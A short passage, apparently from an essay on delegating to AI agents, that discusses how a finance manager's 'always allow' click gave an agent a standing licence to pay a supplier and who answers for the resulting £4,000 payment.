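This distinction blurs when nobody intended to write a rule. Under a test Huang draws from research on delegation, an instruction grants a licence instead of defining a task if nobody can specify the expected outcome. The finance manager thought she was approving an invoice, but her click gave the agent a licence to pay a supplier.

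She should answer for her judgement of the £4,000 invoice, and for choosing a lasting permission without asking what it covered. The head of finance, or whoever owns the payment process, should answer for allowing such permissions without limits and for not requiring a separate check of new bank details. The agent's maker should answer for a button that stored only a name, especially if the prompt did not make this clear. The company should answer to anyone who lost money, and it should look for every other "always allow" rule its staff have created for a supplier.
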